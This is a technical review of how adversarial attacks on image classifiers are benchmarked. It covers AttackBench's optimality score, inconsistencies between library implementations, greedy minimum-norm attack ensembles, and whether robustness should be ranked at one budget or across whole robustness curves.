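A smaller area means a stronger attack. Let d_i be the norm of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack finds for image i, with d_i = 0 if the model already misclassifies the image and d_i = ∞ if the attack fails. Each image counts as robust until ε reaches d_i, so the area is the average of min(d_i, ε₀) over the images.

The area alone can't be compared between models, because a more accurate or more robust model gives every attack a larger one. Cinà and colleagues therefore build a reference curve by taking the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. They set ε₀ to the budget at which this curve reaches zero. Scionis and colleagues write the resulting score, which AttackBench calls local optimality, as

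score = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − AUREC_a)/(ρ(0)·ε₀ − AUREC_best),

where ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area under a curve that never falls, so an attack that never succeeds scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and two attacks find perturbations of these sizes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | Score |
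|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.82 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.567 | 0.91 |
| Best for each image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.533 | 1 |

Here ε₀ is 0.9, so B's third perturbation counts as 0.9 in B's area. A scores (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.533) = 0.82, and B scores (0.9 − 0.567)/(0.9 − 0.533) = 0.91.

B wins partly because its poor result on the third image doesn't count in full. Adding a fourth image for which both attacks find a perturbation of norm 3 raises ε₀ to 3, so B's 1.2 now counts in full. The areas become 1.2 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.15 for the reference, and the scores become 0.97 for A and 0.95 for B. The added image reverses the ranking even though both attacks did equally well on it.

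The hardest image determines ε₀, even in a test set of 10,000. A very large ε₀ pushes the scores of all reasonable attacks towards 1, so a two-point gap can mean different things on different models. Cinà and colleagues consider this appropriate because small perturbations are harder to find on a robust model, so the penalty for missing them should be milder. The score also depends on the other attacks in the benchmark. A strong new attack lowers the reference curve, which lowers the scores of the attacks it beats.

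### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 networks, including an undefended one and a k-WTA network from Xiao and colleagues, and four ImageNet networks. The paper and the AttackBench website both give a total of 815 experiments, but the paper's breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

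The table lists the three best attacks for each norm and their average scores across the models, in per cent. BIM is the repeated sign step of Kurakin and colleagues, adapted to other norms. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the relative weights of perturbation size and error as it runs.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
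| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

Auto-PGD does very well for an attack that needs a search over ε. One attack leads by a wide margin only under ℓ0. Almost all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the first-placed ones uses a fixed step size.

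The tie between DDN and Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 comes from the k-WTA network, which obscures its gradients. DDN leads by 0.1 to 7.6 points on the other four networks but trails by 9.6 points on k-WTA. Without k-WTA, the averages would be 95.3% for DDN and 92.9% for Auto-PGD. The effect on FAB is much larger, as its AdvLib version scores 1.2% on k-WTA, which lowers its ℓ2 average from 94.0% to 75.4%.

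The lead developers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN also helped create AttackBench, which ranks σ-zero first under ℓ0 and DDN first under ℓ2. Nothing suggests that they favoured their own attacks, and the code is public. But the limit of 2,000 queries suits DDN and FMN well, because it was chosen to match the 1,000 steps common in earlier papers, including those that introduced these two attacks. Scionis and colleagues also object that the benchmark judges each attack in isolation and gives them all the same number of queries, although some gain almost nothing after the first 200.

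### One attack in several versions

Implementations of the same attack often differ more than the leading attacks differ from each other. The table compares versions of five attacks under ℓ2 on the CIFAR-10 network from Wang and colleagues, which was adversarially trained with extra data. ART, Foolbox, TorchAttacks and AdvLib are software libraries.

| Attack | A strong version | A weak version |
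|---|---|---|
| PGD | TorchAttacks, 94.9% | AdvLib, 29.4% |
| BIM | Foolbox, 95.3% | ART, 23.8% |
| FMN | original, 96.4% | Foolbox, 48.0% |
| Auto-PGD | original, 96.0% | ART, 54.3% |
| DeepFool | Foolbox, 50.0% | ART, 48.1% |

All ten versions eventually fooled the network on at least 94% of images, so the weak ones mostly succeeded with larger perturbations than necessary. Cinà and colleagues found that the best versions usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original code, but the table shows that AdvLib and Foolbox also contain weak ones.

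In the most striking case, Auto-PGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version averages 90.9% and ART's about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the default number of random restarts, which is five in ART and one in the original. During the search over ε, the extra restarts use up queries at large values, so the attack reaches the query limit before trying smaller ones.

Restarts probably explain only part of the difference. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's version scores 95.8% under ℓ2, only two points below the original, but 12% under ℓ1, compared with 96% for the original. ART's ℓ1 version may also lack the sparse steps or the exact projection that Croce and Hein designed for that norm.

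On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scores 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scores 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib's version defaults to the DLR loss and the original to cross-entropy. The choice of loss can matter, but gaps of nearly 60 points seem too large for it to explain. The original also did about as well as AdvLib's version on ImageNet under ℓ1, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. A fault in how the original code works with the search or with large images seems at least as likely an explanation.

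Some versions hardly ran. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can only have counted as successful on the 5.2% of images that the network already gets wrong. In a separate ℓ∞ test with one image at a time instead of batches of 128, the same version matched the best implementations, at about 98.5%.

The broken ℓ2 run also reveals a problem with the scores. It fools no further images, so it should score 0 by the formula, but the paper lists it at 66.2%. The software that calculates the scores must therefore treat failures differently from the published definition, which makes the scores of attacks that often fail unreliable. The problem hardly affects the leading attacks, because they succeed on nearly every image, except VFGA, which fails on 36% of ImageNet images.

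In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise checking an attack's code carefully before using it to evaluate a model. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since turned the benchmark into a Python library (*AttackBenchLib*), which should make such checks easier.

### Are default settings fair?

AttackBench runs nearly every attack with its default settings. This keeps the benchmark's developers from tuning their favorite attacks, and it matches what most users do. But defaults are chosen for a particular use and may not suit another. For example, five restarts are sensible for a single test at one ε but work very badly when ten tests share 2,000 queries.

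The rule also has exceptions. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each weight by default, so Cinà and colleagues reduced both the number of steps per weight and the number of weights tried to fit the query limit. They had little choice, but the attack's result depends on how they divided the queries between the two.

B&B was among the worst attacks in AttackBench. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, it averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it probably never found a misclassified image to start from. After Croce and Hein fixed the same problem with a small repair in their ℓ1 tests, B&B was often the strongest competitor to their own attack.

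So the ranking is a good guide to which implementation to download for a test with 2,000 queries, but a much weaker guide to which method is best. One could compare methods by giving each the same amount of tuning on models outside the benchmark, but that would take far more computation, and some attacks would benefit more than others. Tuning can change a ranking, as it did when Mura and colleagues tuned FMN and it overtook Auto-PGD on most of their models.

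### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

Building all the attacks from the same code also removes differences between implementations. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits existing attacks into six components and combines them in every possible way. The options are four losses, three ways of reweighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, starting at random or not, and using Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable or not. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

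Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked the attacks on MNIST by the perturbation needed to push accuracy below 1%. Under ℓ2, the best new combination needed half as large a perturbation as the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool and FAB came 136th and 137th of 192 because they never reached 1%, although they removed most of the network's accuracy with tiny perturbations. The researchers concluded that a single threshold is a crude measure and used the area between curves instead.

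Their reference curve uses the single most effective attack at each budget. AttackBench uses the best attack for each image, so its curve can be lower but never higher, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

Sheatsley and colleagues also include computing time in the budget:

budget = ‖δ‖p + θ × time.

Suppose one attack finds a perturbation of norm 0.2 in 0.5 seconds, and another finds one of norm 0.3 in 0.1 seconds. The first has the smaller budget only if θ is below 0.25, or below 0.5 on a computer twice as fast. The budget makes the trade-off between norm and time explicit, but θ has no natural value, and a ranking from one machine may not hold on another.

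With θ = 0, the comparison gives every attack 1,000 iterations, even if the attack needs a gradient for every class at each one. Such attacks therefore get more queries, a weakness that AttackBench later addressed. But most attacks converged within 100 iterations, so the extra queries may not have mattered much.

The rankings changed a lot between settings. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any of the other six datasets, which included network traffic and malware as well as images. AttackBench averages over nine image classifiers, so its results could be a poor guide to how attacks rank on a very different model.

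How well a component worked also depended on the rest of the attack. Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, won half of the 503 significant comparisons between optimisers, more than any other, yet few of the top attacks in AttackBench use it. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairings, whereas Croce and Hein found DLR stronger on average with Auto-PGD. Sheatsley and colleagues didn't tune each of the 576 combinations, and they simplified some known attacks, so a component may have lost because of poor settings.

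### SDM: equal steps, unequal losses

Comparisons that give every attack the same number of queries can still be unequal in other important ways. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed-budget attack that addresses a familiar weakness of cross-entropy loss, which can rise without causing an error. In the paper's example, the model correctly classifies an image with a loss of 1.196 but misclassifies one with a loss of 1.057. SDM first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to a ratio loss that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class by lowering those of the others in turn.

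The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, against a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training (VAT) and three variants of it.

| Attack | VAT | MART | HAT | LOAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.6% | 48.5% | 46.9% | 45.1% | 49.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.3% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.3% | 53.7% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| SDM | 58.8% | 54.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
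| AutoAttack | 58.7% | 55.1% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 54.6% |

The first four attacks each took 500 steps against the same networks with the same ε. The time per step was also similar, at 7.3 milliseconds for PGD, 8.4 for Auto-PGD and 8.2 for SDM with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images. This part of the comparison is fair by AttackBench's standard.

The attacks did not all divide their steps in the same way, though. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and SDM had one run of 500 steps, while Auto-PGD had ten runs of 50, half as long as its runs in AutoAttack. The difference matters more in a second experiment with fewer steps, where Auto-PGD always had at least five restarts. With ten steps in total, each run had only two, too few for Auto-PGD to adapt its step size. Liu and colleagues conclude that Auto-PGD is inadequate when computation is scarce, but a single run of ten steps would have been a fairer test.

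They also chose how to divide SDM's steps by testing it on VAT and MART, two of the four defences in the table, and did not tune the other attacks this way. This probably had little effect on the main results. With 50 steps, the results for different divisions differed by only a few hundredths of a point on average, and SDM's lead over Auto-PGD is just as large on HAT and LOAT, which were not used for tuning.

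The losses matter more. Auto-PGD apparently used cross-entropy, since it broke almost every image that PGD broke and few others. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the margin and beats Auto-PGD by 2.4 points on average, more than half of SDM's 4.2-point lead. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, Auto-PGD was 5.5 points stronger with DLR than with cross-entropy. SDM's lead may therefore come mostly from its loss rather than its stages. Running Auto-PGD with SDM's loss, and SDM's stages with DLR, would show how much each part contributes.

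AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, is slightly stronger than SDM on average, but SDM needs 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.4 points on average over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so SDM finds some adversarial examples that the standard ensemble misses.

SDM's advantage also depends on ε. Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on VAT networks at six ℓ∞ and six ℓ2 budgets on each of the two datasets. In their results, SDM leads at only 12 of the 24 settings, although they report that it had the highest success rate at all of them. Auto-PGD leads or ties for the lead at the other 12, which are the larger budgets in each series, but its lead is never much more than half a percentage point.

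## Whole robustness curves instead of one budget

Whether SDM or Auto-PGD did better depended on ε, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on it too. RobustBench ranks models at one agreed budget for each norm. Scionis and colleagues want to rank them by the whole robustness curve instead, and to measure that curve with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. In their results, the ranking depends heavily on the budget under ℓ2 and much less under ℓ∞. Their ensembles measure whole curves better than AutoAttack does, but improve on it little at the standard budgets when the attack uses the norm the model was trained to resist.

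### Curves that cross

The robustness curves of two models cross when one resists small perturbations better and the other resists large ones better. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε for this kind of reason. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞.

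| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single budget.

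A crossing at a very large budget is a poor reason to prefer either model. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The larger budget is nearly five times the usual one, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models. As ε changed, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. For example, at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ has 70.3% robust accuracy, while one that Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together has 58.9%. At larger budgets, Maini's network is ahead.

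Changes in rank exaggerate the changes in accuracy, though. At ε = 0.5, seven of the 20 models have accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a gain of 3.5 points would move the lowest of them up five places. Only five of the 20 had any ℓ2 training, and RobustBench tests models under the norm used in their training, so most of these models would not appear on its ℓ2 list.

### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, as AttackBench does for its reference curve. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier and use AttackBench's optimality score to measure how close an attack comes to it.

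The pool contains seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, though not every method works under every norm. Each method runs first without a target class, then against each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and then from five random starts if it supports them. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, so under ℓ2 the pool takes about 95 runs and up to 95,000 queries per image. That is too much computation to repeat for every new model, so the aim is to get most of the benefit from a small part of the pool.

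### Spending queries where they help most

An ensemble is a list of how many queries each run receives. Scionis and colleagues build it greedily on 17 of their 30 models and keep the other 13 for testing. Because they record each run's best perturbation every ten queries, they can compute any ensemble's score without rerunning the attacks.

The ensemble starts empty. At every step, the algorithm considers giving each run more queries, in multiples of 100, and calculates

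gain per query = (average score after the change − average score now)/(queries added).

It repeatedly makes the change with the largest gain per query until it has used the budget or no change improves the score. A restart is available only if the ordinary run is already in the ensemble, and a run aimed at a less likely class can't receive more queries than one aimed at a more likely class.

Here are two steps with invented numbers, for two attacks that may receive 200 or 400 queries each:

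| Step | Possible change | Score afterwards | Gain per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add A with 200 queries | 80% | **40** |
| 1 | Add A with 400 | 88% | 22 |
| 1 | Add B with 200 | 76% | 38 |
| 1 | Add B with 400 | 90% | 22.5 |
| 2 | Raise A from 200 to 400 | 88% | 4 |
| 2 | Add B with 200 | 91% | **5.5** |
| 2 | Add B with 400 | 95% | 3.75 |

Step 1 adds A. Step 2 adds B because B finds small perturbations for some of the images on which A does badly. Together they reach 91% with 400 queries, while B alone would reach 90% with the same number.

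Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an earlier version of this rule at a single ε in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most new images per step of computation. They prove that, on the model used to build it, the ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns: adding an attack to an ensemble can't break more new images than adding it to part of that ensemble, since the other attacks may already have broken some of them. Distances show diminishing returns too, but Scionis and colleagues also restrict which runs are allowed, and they present their algorithm as a heuristic.

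They stop it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a user can start with 4,000 and extend the same run later. Under ℓ1, FMN's main run gets only 100 queries even in the largest ensemble. Under ℓ2, more than half of the 12,000 queries go to PDGD, a close relative of PDPGD, and DDN gets none, although it ranked first under ℓ2 in AttackBench. An attack that does well alone can still add too little per query to be included in the ensemble.

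### A score for defences

The same idea turned around gives a score for models. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that the ensemble found against each model, and keep the largest of these. The resulting curve, the defence frontier, describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is

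score = area under the model's curve/area under the defence frontier.

Both areas run up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends further, so the area under each model's curve is the average size of the smallest perturbations found, counting zero for images the model gets wrong without any perturbation. The score therefore ranks models by their average distance to an error. Adding a new model to the pool can change every model's score but not the order of the existing models.

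An average gives a lot of weight to a few very robust images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model P needs perturbations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three images, and model Q needs 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8. The frontier is 0.6, 0.7 and 1.8, so P scores 2.1/3.1, or 68%, and Q scores 2.4/3.1, or 77%. Yet at ε = 0.5, P classifies all three images correctly and Q only one. If perturbations larger than 1 change what a person would see in the picture, Q scores higher only because it resists perturbations that a model doesn't need to resist.

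On the real models, ranking by the score can differ sharply from the standard ranking. The table shows five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, measured with the 12,000-query ensemble.

| Model and training norm | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank | Whole-curve score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
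| Gowal and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| Jiang and colleagues, ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| Maini and colleagues, three norms | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

Jiang's network moves up 11 places. But among the four networks trained only for ℓ2, only two swap places, and those two were 0.1 points apart at ε = 0.5. Four models are too few to be sure, but the choice of budget seems to matter less on a leaderboard of models trained for the same norm.

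The ℓ∞ results support the same conclusion. No CIFAR-10 model moves by more than two places between the ranking at 8/255 and the ranking by score. The network from Gowal and colleagues moves from third to first, so its curve must cross those of the two models that were ahead of it. The order of the other models barely changes.

The norm matters much more than the budget here. Gowal's network ranks first by score under ℓ∞, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Jiang's ranks in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. Comparing networks by score therefore still requires choosing a norm, though not an ε.

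### The ensembles against AutoAttack

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't search for the smallest perturbation. To draw a robustness curve for it, Scionis and colleagues ran it on each model at the standard budget and at nine others, chosen from the distances in the attack frontier, and joined the ten results with straight lines. The table shows average optimality scores on the 13 models that weren't used to build the ensembles.

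| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Models on which 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

Most of these wins are narrow. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles and AutoAttack are less than one point apart in 20 of the 39 comparisons, including all 13 under ℓ∞. The ensembles' median lead is 0.2 points under ℓ∞, 1.2 under ℓ1 and 2.5 under ℓ2. The largest lead is 4.8 points, on an ImageNet model under ℓ2. The comparison doesn't include AutoAttack for ℓ0, but the ensemble scores at least 98.1% on all 13 models under that norm.

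The ensembles do less well at the standard budgets, where they lose narrowly to AutoAttack under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, the 12,000-query ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models and lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points more on average. Under ℓ2, it leads by 1.5 points on average, largely because of three ImageNet models where it leads by 3.9 to 4.8 points. On the other ten models, it never leads by more than 1.5 points.

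Twelve of the 13 models were trained for ℓ∞ and the other for ℓ0. Models trained for ℓ1 or ℓ2 appear only among the 17 used to build the ensembles, so the ensembles should have an advantage on them. Even so, at ε = 0.5, AutoAttack ties with the ensemble on three of the four networks trained only for ℓ2 and wins on the fourth by 0.1 points. On Jiang's ℓ1-trained network, the ensemble leads by 0.3 points at ε = 12. So AutoAttack seems to miss perturbations mostly when it attacks a model in a norm the model wasn't trained for. That is a weakness when measuring a model's robustness to unexpected kinds of change, but it hardly affects RobustBench's rankings.

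### What each side spends

AutoAttack skips images it has already broken. At the standard budgets, it averaged about 1,600 queries per image under ℓ1, 4,300 under ℓ2 and 5,100 under ℓ∞ across the 13 models. The ensembles allow the full 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries for every image. Under ℓ1, the 4,000-query ensemble did worse than AutoAttack at the standard budget on 11 of the 13 models, despite allowing more than twice as many queries per image.

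When measuring a whole curve, AutoAttack needs more queries than an ensemble. It uses nearly 10,000 queries on each image that survives all four attacks. If the nine additional budgets are evenly spread, so that about half of the images survive on average, ten runs take more than 40,000 queries per image. An ensemble covers every budget in one run, using at most 12,000 queries per image.

The smaller ensembles can also save work when a new model is clearly worse than an old one. In an example from Scionis and colleagues, the curve of Maini's network (the new model) after 4,000 queries is already below that of Gowal's network (the old one) after 12,000 at every ℓ∞ budget. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so there is no need to continue. This shows only that the new model can't reach the old one's measured robustness. A stronger attack might also lower the old model's curve,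 so the true order could be different.

### Is the comparison fair?

The straight lines between AutoAttack's ten results are one source of error. Suppose a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack would be 20% at ε = 1, 8% at 1.5 and 4% at 2, but the attack is run only at 1 and 2. The straight line gives 12% at 1.5, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This happens wherever a curve flattens out, as curves often do near zero. Where a curve gets steeper, the line makes AutoAttack look stronger. Scionis and colleagues don't estimate the error, and under ℓ∞ it could easily be larger than the typical gap of 0.2 points. It probably can't explain the ℓ2 result, since the ensembles also lead at ε = 0.5 and ε = 3, where AutoAttack's figures are not interpolated.

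AutoAttack was also built for a different task. It runs at full effort at each of the ten budgets, so it isn't short of computation. But the greedy algorithm chose the ensembles to maximise the score used in the comparison, and AutoAttack was not tuned for that score.

Taking the attack frontier from the same pool as the ensembles affects how close the scores are to 100%, but not which side wins on any one model. Both sides' scores use the same frontier and the same upper limit for ε, so the side with the smaller area under its curve wins, whatever the frontier is. A score of 99.6% means that an ensemble found nearly everything its own pool could find, but all the attacks in the pool could be missing the same perturbations.

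They are likely to do so on a model that hides its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases, such as the k-WTA network. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say black-box attacks could be added to the pool. Until they are, the ensembles shouldn't be the only test of a new kind of defence.

Nine of the 13 test models come from the same papers or projects as a model used to build the ensembles. But the ensembles also beat AutoAttack on the other four under all three norms, by similar margins, so there is little sign that the ensembles are overfitted to familiar models.

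### The case for one agreed budget

A single budget allows a simple, refutable claim, such as "at least 60% of test images withstand any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255". A whole-curve score of 75% depends on which other models are in the pool and doesn't show what the model withstands. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model for this reason, though they also recommend plotting accuracy against ε to catch faulty attacks.

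Agreeing on one of the usual budgets also limits the comparison to perturbations that should leave an image's true label unchanged. The whole-curve score includes every budget up to the one that makes the most robust model misclassify its most robust image, and at that budget many other images may be hard for people to recognise. Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, object that nobody has given concrete reasons for the usual values. But they accept that some way to tell small perturbations from large ones is still necessary, especially when curves cross.

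Finally, an attack that has only one budget to test can use all its queries on that budget. The greedy rule helps with this too. AutoAE built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model. Across 45 leading RobustBench defences, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 44 and found a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation on 29. Better allocation of queries is therefore not in itself an argument for whole curves.

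Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack without parameters to tune consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation. The minimum-norm ensembles don't meet that condition at the standard ℓ∞ budgets, where they use more queries than AutoAttack and do slightly worse.

A result at a single budget may not show that a model only just passes the test. Risse and colleagues plotted the curves of two networks trained with large margins and adversarial training, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST. Both curves change slope close to ε = 0.1, the budget used in training. This could mean that training moved the decision boundary just far enough from many images to pass at 0.1, with little benefit at larger budgets. Such a model would do very well on a leaderboard that tests only at 0.1, and readers would need the curve to see how quickly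 its robustness falls at larger budgets.

One run of a minimum-norm ensemble gives both kinds of result, so they are easy to publish together. The agreed budget seems the better basis for a ranking, with AutoAttack as an additional check at that budget. The curve can show whether a model keeps its lead at nearby budgets. If two curves cross within the range where the images are still clear to people, neither model is more robust overall, and the choice between them depends on how large the perturbations are likely to be in practice.
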